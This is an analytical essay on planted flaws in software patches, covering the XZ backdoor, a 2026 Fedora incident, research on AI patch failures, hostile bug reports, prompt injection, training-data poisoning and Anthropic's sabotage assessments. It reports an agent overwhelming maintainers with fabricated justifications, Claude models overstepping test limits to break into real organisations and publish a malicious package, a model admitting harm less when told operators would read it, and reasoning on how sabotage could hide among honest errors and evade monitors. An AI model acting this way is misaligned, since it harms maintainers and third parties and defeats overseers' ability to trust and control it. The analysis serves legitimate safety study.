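XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux distributions include. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches, and within about two years became a co-maintainer who could publish releases. On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor, as did version 5.6.1, released in March. The backdoor let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a computer remotely.

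The saboteur here was one of the people who normally reviewed other contributors' changes. The project's original maintainer, a volunteer, had handed over much of the work, and the saboteur could publish a release without anyone else's approval. Distributions could inspect the new version before passing it on, but several, including Debian and Fedora, added it to their development or test versions without noticing anything wrong.

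Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor while measuring performance on a computer running Debian's development version. Logins used a surprising amount of processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. Freund traced the delay to XZ and announced the backdoor on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. The backdoor hadn't yet reached the stable Linux versions that most servers run.

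Freund wasn't looking for sabotage. A version of the backdoor that didn't slow down logins might well have reached those servers, and it's hard to say how long it would have stayed there. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan or the 2003 intruder.

Some people responded by calling for two-factor authentication. On Fedora's mailing list, one participant objected that this would not have stopped the backdoor, because an authorized maintainer had apparently introduced it. The objection also applies to a misaligned patching agent, which would be using its own account with its operator's permission.

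### The agent at Fedora

On May 27, 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance at Fedora, wrote to a longtime contributor, copying two Fedora mailing lists, about an AI agent that seemed to be running the contributor's account. The agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to the account, which had no authority to fix those packages in Fedora. It had closed other reports with comments that merely restated the problem or confidently recommended something risky. According to AI Beat (2026), another Fedora participant, Yanko Kaneti, had noticed the odd changes first. Williamson traced the activity back to April 7.

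The agent had also been submitting code. Joe Brockmeier's LWN report, *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), describes one of its changes to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The agent presented the change as the fix for a bug that made installation fail, but it made the installer copy a kernel setting into the finished system, which seemed unrelated to the failure. When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with generated justifications that, as Williamson put it, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Another developer, Eric Sandeen, later looked at the kernel's code and could find no explanation for the crash the change was supposed to prevent, except that the model had made it up.

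Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team wrote that the team had spent quite a lot of time reviewing what looked like the work of an eager newcomer. The replies were a little strange but plausible, and they answered the team's questions. The Context (2026) argues that reviewers normally have some leverage over contributors because contributors dislike being turned down and care about their reputations, while an agent can keep producing rebuttals without limit. The Anaconda case fits that argument, although a single exchange can't show how common the problem is.

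By May 28 the Anaconda team had removed the incorrect fix from its code. A developer then asked whether any of the agent's changes had reached users. Kolman found that two had gone out two days earlier in Anaconda 45.5 (the exchange is on Fedora's developer list). He suggested withdrawing that version and planned to build a new one from the cleaned-up code the next day.

It is not clear who was running the agent. The contributor told Williamson privately, and then told the list, that someone had stolen the account's credentials. Williamson noticed that the new messages didn't read like the contributor's earlier ones, and that the GitHub account they gave as the official one was an hour old. Williamson wrote that the contributor might have been telling the truth, or might have been running the agent all along. An attacker might also have still controlled the email address and been writing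 the replies.

It's FOSS's later article *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treats the theft of the account as a fact, while LWN's *Fedora* refers to an "alleged" compromise. The account's activity in the bug tracker goes back to at least 2016. One of the GitHub accounts that submitted the patches has since been disabled, which makes it hard to reconstruct everything the agent did on GitHub.

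No one has established malice either. Williamson went through the account's bug reports for the year and reported that nothing so far looked "outright malicious". A saboteur would also have had little reason to draw attention by reassigning dozens of bugs. The choice of projects might suggest malice, since one of the five patched projects that AI Beat lists, LXQt-PolicyKit, helps desktop programs obtain administrator rights, but the others included an image viewer and an audio tool.

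Kolman worried that the early stage of an attack like the one on XZ could look very similar, with a new contributor slowly earning trust through harmless changes. That's true, but an agent told only to fix bugs would leave the same trail. LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* calls the motive "still a mystery".

The Fedora incident shows that an agent can get a wrong patch past maintainers who had doubts about it, and there was no sign of a sophisticated plan. It is not a confirmed case of an AI agent sabotaging a security patch on its own initiative. The Anaconda change was an ordinary bug fix, nobody has shown that it made the installer less secure, and a person may have been directing the agent throughout. Even if someone stole the account, the agent may have done exactly what its operator wanted.

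Fedora's engineering committee later voted to require two-factor authentication for "provenpackagers", the contributors who can change almost any package in the distribution. Fedora's *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?* gives existing members three months to set it up. The requirement makes the most powerful accounts harder to steal, but it probably wouldn't have stopped this agent. Fabio Valentini pointed out on the developer list that the agent had acted through the bug tracker and GitHub, which have separate accounts.

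### What caught each case

| Case | Review before the change went in | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | None, because the intruder bypassed it | Less than 24 hours | An automatic comparison of two copies |
| Minnesota, 2020 | Maintainers turned down all three flawed patches | Never merged | The researchers' own paper |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | The saboteur was a maintainer | About five weeks after release | An engineer looking into slow logins |
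| Fedora, 2026 | Maintainers objected, then merged | At least two days in a release | Erratic behavior in the bug tracker |

Review before merging kept the bad code out only in the Minnesota case. The 2003 change bypassed review, and in the XZ case the attacker was in charge of it. Review partly worked at Fedora, where someone saw that the patch was doubtful but then gave in.

Only BitMover's comparison had been set up in advance to find unauthorized changes. Freund found the XZ backdoor by noticing its effect on speed. People at Fedora looked again at the Anaconda patch because the same account was disrupting the bug tracker. If the agent had submitted only code, the patch might still be there. A careful saboteur would try to avoid both noticeable effects on speed and disruptive activity elsewhere.

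Companies that run patching agents can check the agents' logs, whereas the Fedora maintainers couldn't be sure who was answering their emails. But maintainers can trust an agent from a well-known AI company from its first patch, and it can submit patches to hundreds of projects at once, while Jia Tan needed about two years to earn the trust of one small project.

### What the record leaves out

All of these cases were discovered, and nobody knows what share of planted flaws people discover. The two known backdoors imply about four in total if people discover half of all planted flaws, and about 200 if they discover 1%. More detail about those two backdoors wouldn't show which estimate is closer.

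The record also understates how long planted flaws last. Suppose saboteurs plant 100 flaws on the same day, 50 clumsy and 50 careful. People find all the clumsy ones after a month, but in the first year they find only 5% of the careful ones, after about six months on average. At the end of the year, the 52 or 53 known flaws would have lasted an average of about five weeks. Anyone who studied them would conclude that planted flaws are found quickly, even though 47 or 48 were still in place.

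Planted flaws were found within 24 hours in 2003 and within five weeks in 2024, but this is not very reassuring because the discovered cases may be the ones with obvious symptoms. The few known cases don't show that there are many hidden backdoors either, since they are also consistent with saboteurs rarely trying.

Attempts that fail early are also missing from the record. If the Minnesota researchers hadn't published their paper, their three flawed patches would have looked like any other patches that maintainers turned down. A maintainer who rejects a bad patch has no particular reason to investigate its author, so some rejected patches may have been real attempts at sabotage. These would be evidence in favor of review if anyone could identify them.

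People may also misjudge whether a flaw they find was deliberate. In 2006 a Debian developer, trying to silence warnings from a testing tool, changed the encryption library OpenSSL in a way that made its secret keys easy to guess. The flaw lasted until 2008. Freedom to Tinker says another of its writers later considered whether it was a deliberate backdoor and concluded that it probably wasn't. That conclusion remained uncertain even though the author and the reason for the change were known. Catalogues record hundreds of incomplete fixes, and usually no one asks whether those were deliberate.

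Having no confirmed case of sabotage by AI agents would also be weak evidence that none had happened. In the earlier example, if the follow-up recognized only half of the flagged sabotage, people had a 30% chance of identifying each sabotaged patch and a 17% chance of missing all five. The agent would have to sabotage nine patches before the chance of missing them all fell below 5%. If each patch had only a 5% chance of being identified, which may be more realistic where one busy maintainer does all the checking, the agent would have to sabotage 59.

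## Experiments on patches written by honest and by compromised agents

Sabotaged patches are harder to recognize when honest patches often go wrong. Several research groups have measured how often patches fail by giving AI systems known bugs to repair and checking the results. In most of these experiments nobody tampered with the system, so the failures are ordinary errors. Fewer studies gave agents hostile text to read or planted material in a model's training data.

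### Six hard vulnerabilities

FLAWED ("fix-like artifacts with embedded defects") is a widely reported August 2026 study from Off-by-1 Labs, the research unit of the password-manager company 1Password. Mierczuk and colleagues chose six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software: Copy Fail in the Linux kernel, and one each in Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging software ActiveMQ, the programming framework Spring AI and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. All six became public between March 26 and May 12, 2026, so they were probably not in the models' training data. The maintainers' fix for each one changed several files, functions or code paths.

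The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In each run, the model received one of nine prompts, which imitated different developers and varied in how complete and correct their information was. The model then wrote a patch in a single attempt, revised it with the help of a validator, or explored the code freely. With 20 runs for every combination of prompt and method, each model wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, or 6,480 patches in total across both models and all vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded 400 runs in which the model seemed to have looked for the official fix, which left 6,080.

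According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of these patches closed the vulnerability without changing how the program behaved or adding a weakness. Another 20.1% closed it but changed something unrelated, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both. A Japanese news summary, HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, reports that 51.5% of all patches failed to close the original vulnerability and 4.5% added a new one. Those shares add up to 56.0%, so about 2% of patches must have done both.

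More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, for example, an unsafe component evaluated text from users. The sound repair was to replace it with a restricted component, but both models often neutralized certain characters in the text before it reached the unsafe one. Their patches stopped the attack in the exploit test, but a different input might still get through. According to 1Password, 17% of patches fixed the vulnerability robustly.

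The share of complete and clean fixes rose to just 31%, even when all the guidance in the prompt was correct and carefully checked. It fell to 15% when the prompt contained wrong information about the cause or the direction of the fix.

Each attempt cost between two and three dollars, including automatic validation. A maintainer could afford dozens of candidate patches but would still have to work out which were sound. Anthropic told 1Password that writing patches has outpaced verifying them. It recommended checking patches by running them as well as reading them, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers.

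### How far to trust the FLAWED figures

Both models also graded each patch, with the model that had written it starting afresh, and the researchers averaged the two grades. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), cites the paper's statement that these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Since there were five possible grades, some mismatches may have been between similar outcomes.

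The graders missed many flawed patches. For Copy Fail, they treated the maintainers' fix as the correct answer, but that fix contained an off-by-one error (a count or limit that was wrong by one), which the maintainers corrected in their next commit. In a set of 783 Copy Fail patches, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught only 24 of them. Counting the other 224 as new vulnerabilities would raise the share of all patches that introduced one from 4.5% to about 8%. For the Chrome vulnerability, around 40% of the patches that took the right approach moved the fault elsewhere instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these as clean.

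The post calls the study disinformation, but both of these errors made the models look better than they were. Its stronger objection is that nobody asked human developers to fix the same six vulnerabilities under the same conditions, so the 26% can't show that people would have done better. The post also notes that the first human fix was defective in both projects where the paper examines one, but two cases are too few to give a rate.

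In *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticizes FLAWED's scholarship, citing arithmetic errors, a short reference list mostly of company blog posts, and a claim that there was "very little prior work". The FLAWED paper doesn't mention AutoPatchBench, a collection of 136 vulnerabilities for testing AI repairs that Meta (2025) had already released. The prediction being tested is also unclear. In the paper, the researchers say they expected the models to fail more than 30% of the time, but in 1Password's summary, the expected success rate was above 67%.

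Several of the parties involved have something at stake. 1Password sells security products. The paper criticizes two patches from Patch the Planet, the program that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. Trail of Bits has published a rebuttal, and it used to employ Hussain and all the study's authors.

The 26% is best read as a rough result for six hard cases. The rate varied a lot between vulnerabilities, and the average includes deliberately wrong prompts. 1Password acknowledges that its default settings and cost limits may have held the agents back. The models are also no longer the newest. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* noted at the time that the researchers had not tested Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models often left a parallel path to the same fault open. This is the most dependable finding because anyone can confirm it by reading the patches,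 which 1Password has published.

### Patches that pass the exploit test

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, checking patches by running them. They began with an older benchmark, SEC-bench, which accepts a patch if it stops one supplied exploit test. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed 97.3% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers suspected this score was misleading, because agents might be reproducing published fixes from their training data or just suppressing the crash.

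About 25% of the patches from three leading agents were almost identical to the developers' own. The agents also tended to edit code near the crash, regardless of where the mistake was. Developers had fixed 92 of the vulnerabilities outside the functions in the crash report. In 64% of those cases, Codex's patch changed one of the functions in the report anyway and still passed.

One of these vulnerabilities was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program calls a function with 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. In one case the compiler used the wrong limit and left them unpacked. When the program ran, another part of mruby expected a list and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The agent added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the exploit test but protected only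 one of several routines that read arguments. Even in that routine, if the first argument was a list, the program would treat it as the full set of arguments and silently compute the wrong answer.

PatchBench consists of 213 vulnerabilities from 32 C or C++ projects, all chosen because the real fix lies outside the functions in the crash report. The researchers moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that an agent couldn't reuse a patch it remembered. They also prepared a reference patch for each task by hand. To test an agent's patch, they used fuzzers to generate more inputs, typically a few dozen, that triggered the same vulnerability, along with harmless inputs. A patch solved the task only if it stopped every triggering input, handled the harmless ones exactly as the reference patch did, and passed the project's own tests.

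Results for seven of the 11 agents show how much the checks matter. OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run different models, and the last three are specialized patching systems.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original exploit test | Passed all security checks | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
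| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Atlantis, both leading models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of patches stopped the original exploit test, but only 45.3% solved the task. Newer models did better. With the same OpenHands software, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16 percentage points more of the tasks than GPT-5. The exploit test results barely reflected this improvement, because both models passed almost every time. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's share of solved tasks only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven tasks were not solved by any agent.

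Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the exploit test but failed another check. In 41 of them, it had added a narrow check near the crash and left other ways to trigger the fault, as in the incomplete fix to the image program. Other agents' failures were cruder. Buttercup stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. Claude Code fixed an overflow in assimp, a library for 3D models, but changed the shapes the library produced. New memory errors on harmless inputs were less common, appearing in about 4% of patches.

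The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are probably higher than for everyday security patches. The researchers also read the patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the Codex patches the checks had accepted left the root cause partly unfixed. In real use, a maintainer with a newly reported vulnerability has no reference patch to compare with. They can compare the program's output before and after the patch, but that won't show whether a change in behavior is a mistake or part of the correct repair.

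### New weaknesses in ordinary bug fixes

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) asked how often AI-written code adds a vulnerability. They used SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports and feature requests from Python projects together with the developers' solutions. Few of the reports and requests are about security. Llama 3.3, an openly available model, wrote changes for about 21,000 of them. The researchers used three static analysis tools to compare the code before and after each change, and kept a warning only if at least two tools had flagged the same file. One researcher then read each remaining case.

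Llama's changes introduced 135 confirmed new vulnerabilities, while the developers' changes for the same requests introduced 12. Llama's vulnerabilities came from 131 requests, or about 0.6% of the total. One project had asked for stronger protection of stored passwords, and Llama wrote a new password check that used MD5, an outdated function that makes stolen passwords quick to guess.

The comparison favored the developers because their code was the final version that projects had merged, while Llama's was unreviewed and Llama couldn't run it. The gap also appeared only after filtering. The tools raised almost as many warnings about the developers' changes (1,398) as about Llama's (1,440), but they rarely agreed on the developers' files. Static tools mostly detect known dangerous patterns, so both totals probably omit many logic errors.

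GPT-5.4 nano, a newer but small commercial model, added three vulnerabilities on a subset of 2,294 requests, compared with two from the developers and nine from Llama. These counts are too small to show whether GPT-5.4 nano was as safe as the developers or less safe.

The researchers also examined published changes from four coding agents on the same subset. Three of the agents added between two and four vulnerabilities each. The fourth, an older setup of OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added 44, but 35 of them came from just three requests. For one of these, OpenHands produced a change more than 500,000 lines long. A maintainer would probably refuse to read a change that size, so the total overstates the danger to a project with even basic review. The smaller changes matter more because a reviewer might accept them.

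Across the study, vulnerable changes tended to touch more files. Most of Llama's vulnerabilities came when it worked from bug reports without code examples, a description of the expected behavior, or steps to reproduce the problem. Vague reports may describe harder problems, so the study doesn't show that better reports would have prevented the mistakes.

### Results from the AI Cyber Challenge

Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck were the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final in August 2025, when seven systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in real open-source software with no human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organizers had written most of the vulnerabilities, modeling them on old bugs,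 so that the models couldn't recall the answers.

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, report that the systems found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities and correctly patched 43. Zhang and colleagues count 63 vulnerabilities in the scored projects, and neither paper explains the difference. The organizers tested each patch against the exploit tests from every team, which is stricter than using just one. Even so, Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of patches by Claude Code and by the winning team, which built Atlantis, that found between 16% and 38% were wrong despite passing all the automatic checks.

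The scoring gave teams little reason to hold back a doubtful patch. According to Zhang and colleagues, a correct patch earned three to six points, while a system that was right only half the time lost about 6% of its score on that challenge. A patch that closed the report but left the vulnerability open would hurt a maintainer more than that. The accuracy of the competition systems may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of agents whose operators penalize mistakes heavily.

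Xu and colleagues then used 19 Java vulnerabilities from the competition to compare Claude Code, a general coding agent, with three specialized systems they had built: a fixed sequence of steps, a single agent that could choose its own steps, and a team of agents. Claude Code repaired 16 of the vulnerabilities, and the best specialized system repaired 13. A difference of three is weak evidence, and a patch only had to stop the supplied exploit test and pass the project's tests. But the larger PatchBench experiment also favored a general agent, Codex, which solved far more tasks than Buttercup or RoboDuck with the same model.

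Shen and colleagues think some of the specialized systems' rules made up for weaknesses in older models and now get in the way. One part of Atlantis, for example, can change only a single function per patch. Such rules also limit how much damage a compromised agent could do. A general agent that can edit any file and run its own commands seems to write better patches, but it also has more places to insert a vulnerability.

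### How honest errors hide deliberate ones

A saboteur could disguise sabotage as one of these honest errors by adding only a check near the crash, as Codex did by mistake in 41 of its 213 PatchBench patches.

Counting the gaps in an agent's patches may not reveal sabotage. Suppose an operator tests an agent's last 100 patches and finds every gap. An honest agent that leaves the vulnerability at least partly open 18% of the time, roughly Codex's rate on PatchBench, would leave about 18 gaps. A compromised agent with the same error rate that left five more on purpose would leave about 23. But an honest agent would leave 23 or more by chance about one time in eight, so that count would not give the operator good reason to suspect sabotage.

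Suppose that honest agents improve until they leave gaps in only 1% of patches. Five deliberate gaps would raise the expected total from one to six. An honest agent would leave six or more in fewer than one in a thousand such batches, so an operator who found six would have strong grounds to investigate. Better patching agents would therefore make sabotage easier to detect and leave fewer accidental gaps for attackers to use.

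The gain in ordinary review would be smaller. In the earlier example of 10,000 patches, if 18% had honest gaps, the reviewer would flag about 1,250 patches, only three of them sabotaged. If 1% had honest gaps, the reviewer would still flag about 260, mostly false alarms on sound patches. The false alarm rate would also have to fall to make the three sabotaged patches easy to pick out.

Everyday patches are probably easier than those in PatchBench, and an agent's honest error rate varies with the task. The operator would therefore need to know the normal error rate for similar code before treating a higher rate as suspicious. For the same reason, a saboteur that left gaps only in the hardest patches would be difficult to spot.

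### Misleading and hostile reports

A misleading bug report can be enough for an outsider to get a bad patch from a patching agent without taking control of it. According to HeadTopics, 24.7% of the patches in FLAWED were complete and clean when the prompt didn't suggest a fix, compared with 7.4% when it suggested a plausible but wrong one. In some runs, the agent followed the suggestion even though its own tools had turned up information that contradicted it.

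Sources differ on the size of this effect. flyingpenguin quotes figures from the original paper in which the success rate fell from 65.0% with correct guidance to 15.2% with wrong guidance. 1Password's summary gives 31% and 15%. 1Password updated the research in October but doesn't explain the difference. In both sets of figures, wrong guidance cuts the success rate by at least half.

The prompts in that study imitated developers who were honestly mistaken. Sajadi and colleagues point to other research in which deliberately hostile bug reports led repair agents to write patches that worked but were insecure. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* that, with some combinations of agent and model, up to 91% of the patches that passed the tests contained the weakness the attacker wanted. Because this percentage excludes patches that failed the tests, it isn't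 the chance that any one hostile report would succeed. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) tested 51 hostile reports in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair*, and 90% led to the kind of patch the attacker wanted.

These rates show that the agents were easy to mislead, but not how often attackers try it. Both teams gave the agents reports designed to cause harm. The agents were from 2025, and newer ones might resist better. Both teams also tested the patches before any person had reviewed them, so the results are weak evidence about a company's whole process, in which staff may confirm the bug before the agent starts and read the patch afterward.

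A released product has also been vulnerable to hostile text. The Gemini CLI vulnerability in FLAWED let an outsider run code through the coding agent by getting it to process hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Mierczuk and colleagues list the vulnerability's severity as 10.0, the highest possible score. An outsider who can run code on the agent's machine may be able to do much more than influence one patch. Google has since fixed the vulnerability.

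If a bad patch followed a wrong explanation in a bug report, that would suggest the mistake came from the report. It wouldn't show whether the reporter was dishonest, because people who report bugs often misunderstand the cause.

### Tampered training data

An outsider could also affect an agent through its model's training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much poisoned data this would take. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

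Before this experiment, many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be very hard for a large model. Supplying a fixed number of documents is much easier. But the hidden behavior was simple. The models produced gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, which anyone using a patching agent would notice at once. The researchers said it was unclear whether the result would hold for much larger models or for more complex behavior, such as writing insecure code.

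Flawed code can enter training data without an attacker. PatchBench showed that some agents' patches closely match fixes that developers have already published. Shen and colleagues also found that some of the published fixes for their candidate vulnerabilities didn't remove the root cause. A model trained on an incomplete fix could repeat the mistake in a new patch, whether or not the original author made it deliberately. No one seems to have measured how often this happens.

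In tests that the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the request had no political content. The share rose to 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike found no evidence that anyone had trained the model to do this, and suggested that the effect might be an accidental result of training it to follow Chinese political rules. The tests involved writing new code, so they don't show that the model would write worse security patches.

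Whatever its cause, a difference of this size would be hard to notice in normal use. Someone who already suspected that Tibet mattered would need about 400 programs with the reference and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would also have to check all 800 accurately for vulnerabilities. Someone who didn't know which subject to test would have to repeat the comparison for each candidate, with a stricter threshold to limit false positives.

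## Evidence on whether AI models would sabotage code of their own accord

A misaligned agent could plant a flaw without outside help, but its patches wouldn't show its intent. AI developers therefore rely on other evidence: how the model behaved in training and tests, how well it can hide its actions, and what would stop it if it tried sabotage. Anthropic has published assessments of this kind since 2025, and its 2026 risk reports list planted flaws in code as a separate danger.

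### The case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, the model that began the Project Glasswing searches. One of the six dangers it describes is that the model could add backdoors to Anthropic's code for later AI models to find. A later model with harmful aims could then break into the company's systems more easily.

Anthropic argues that a model would find it hard to plant flaws in code effectively. Any large codebase already has accidental flaws, so a planted one would have to be much more useful than those. It would also have to be easy for a later model to notice but hard for Anthropic's staff to notice. The model would probably need careful strategy, many attempts or both, and a lot of skill to avoid raising an alarm.

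Anthropic also thinks Mythos Preview is very unlikely to have lasting goals that would lead to many sabotage attempts. Monitoring during training found no sign of such goals, and earlier Claude models had done a great deal of work without showing any. In simulations that gave Mythos Preview a chance to tamper with important internal code, testers saw no skillful, consistently subtle sabotage. When Anthropic deliberately tried to train misaligned models, small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment.

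Some of this evidence is weaker for Mythos Preview than for the models before it. The deliberately misaligned models were much less capable than Mythos Preview, and the jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. Anthropic has only "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six dangers.

Anthropic expects that any vulnerability the model added would most likely be a side effect of some other task. For example, the model might get around a security restriction that was blocking its work and leave a permanent weakness. Anthropic has no evidence that the model would hide such a change or make it hard for a reviewer to find.

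Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could reason without writing its reasoning down, keep secrets, and act carefully when a mistake would expose it. It concluded that the model struggles with subtlety, though less than earlier models, and probably couldn't hide a consistent goal through all the tests. Much of the case depends on this conclusion, because clean test results would be weak evidence if the model could hide its aims.

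A sabotage attempt would still have to get past several safeguards. Employees who use the model might notice something odd, automated monitors examine records of its work, and other checks cover proposed code changes. Anthropic reviews security-relevant code more consistently than early research code. Limits on network traffic might stop an intruder from using an undetected backdoor. Anthropic rates the model's lack of inclination to sabotage code, the monitoring and the other security measures as "moderate" protections.

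### Catching only a few attempts

Anthropic says that catching "a relatively low percentage" of attempts to insert backdoors would probably prevent significant harm. It doesn't claim that it would catch most of them. It also says that a low catch rate would probably be enough to prevent significant harm from tampering with safety research, because one discovery would lead staff to search for similar attempts and deal with most of them.

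The claim is reasonable if the model has to try many times, since even a weak reviewer will probably catch at least one attempt unless they all fall in the same blind spot. But catching one helps stop the rest only if someone recognizes it as sabotage and can find the other backdoors before anyone uses them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts the recognition step in a similar argument from August. The signs of a serious plan might look much like the misbehavior that Anthropic already sees and tolerates, in which case nobody would start a search.

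A search would at least be practical inside Anthropic, which owns the code, keeps records of the model's work and can stop using the model. The assumption that the model would need many attempts is less certain, because a model that could recognize one unusually good opportunity and handle it well might need only one. The claim therefore depends on how limited the model's subtlety is, and it will weaken as models get better at long, careful work.

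The claim is weaker still for patches to other people's software. A maintainer who treats a gap as an ordinary mistake and fixes it may never tell the company that runs the agent, and the company can't search or repair the outside systems that a bad patch has reached.

### Whose software the reports cover

The April report covers only use of the model inside Anthropic, leaving out dangers from outside use because only a small set of customers had access. But those customers included some very large software makers. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the companies that planned to use the model on cybersecurity problems.

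Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, adds sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments, for a total of eight dangers. According to thezvi, the August report also lists eight, again including "code backdoors to help future misaligned models". The list does not include patches for open-source projects. A backdoor in the Linux kernel might well help a later model break into an AI company, but the strength of Anthropic's own code review does not show whether a kernel maintainer would catch it.

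Anthropic also set a high threshold for harm. In April, it gave priority to actions that could greatly raise the likelihood of major harm from more powerful future AI systems, for example by increasing the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. A backdoor that let criminals steal customer records from thousands of companies might not qualify, so a "very low" rating doesn't rule out a good deal of less harmful sabotage. The evidence about the model's inclinations applies to security patches, since the same model may write them, but the evidence about Anthropic's monitoring and network limits mostly doesn't.

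### From "very low" to "low"

In its first report of this kind, Anthropic (2025) rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as very low but "not completely negligible". The rating for Opus 4.6 was almost the same, and Mythos Preview's was "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the document that accompanied Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the rating was originally "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25.

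*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the assessment also covered Model 2, a new internal model more capable than Mythos 5. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), so a misaligned model would have had many opportunities to sabotage it.

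thezvi explains that Anthropic chose the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain of the report's individual arguments, which still pointed to a very low risk from the listed dangers. The rating doesn't mean that Anthropic had caught a model planting backdoors. thezvi agrees with the rating but not with all of the reasoning, and particularly doubts that addressing the eight listed dangers also addresses the unlisted ones.

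### Models that broke into real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Each test asked a model to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

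Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and PyPI removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to examine them. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's database.

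Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its steps.

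The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility more often but was about as likely to carry on. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. In another replay, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since reading it.

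Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in a way that favored continuing. It found no attempt to conceal their actions, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the assigned task. That is some evidence against strategic sabotage, which would require at least a hidden aim. The models weren't entirely candid, though. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise, a difference Anthropic calls small.

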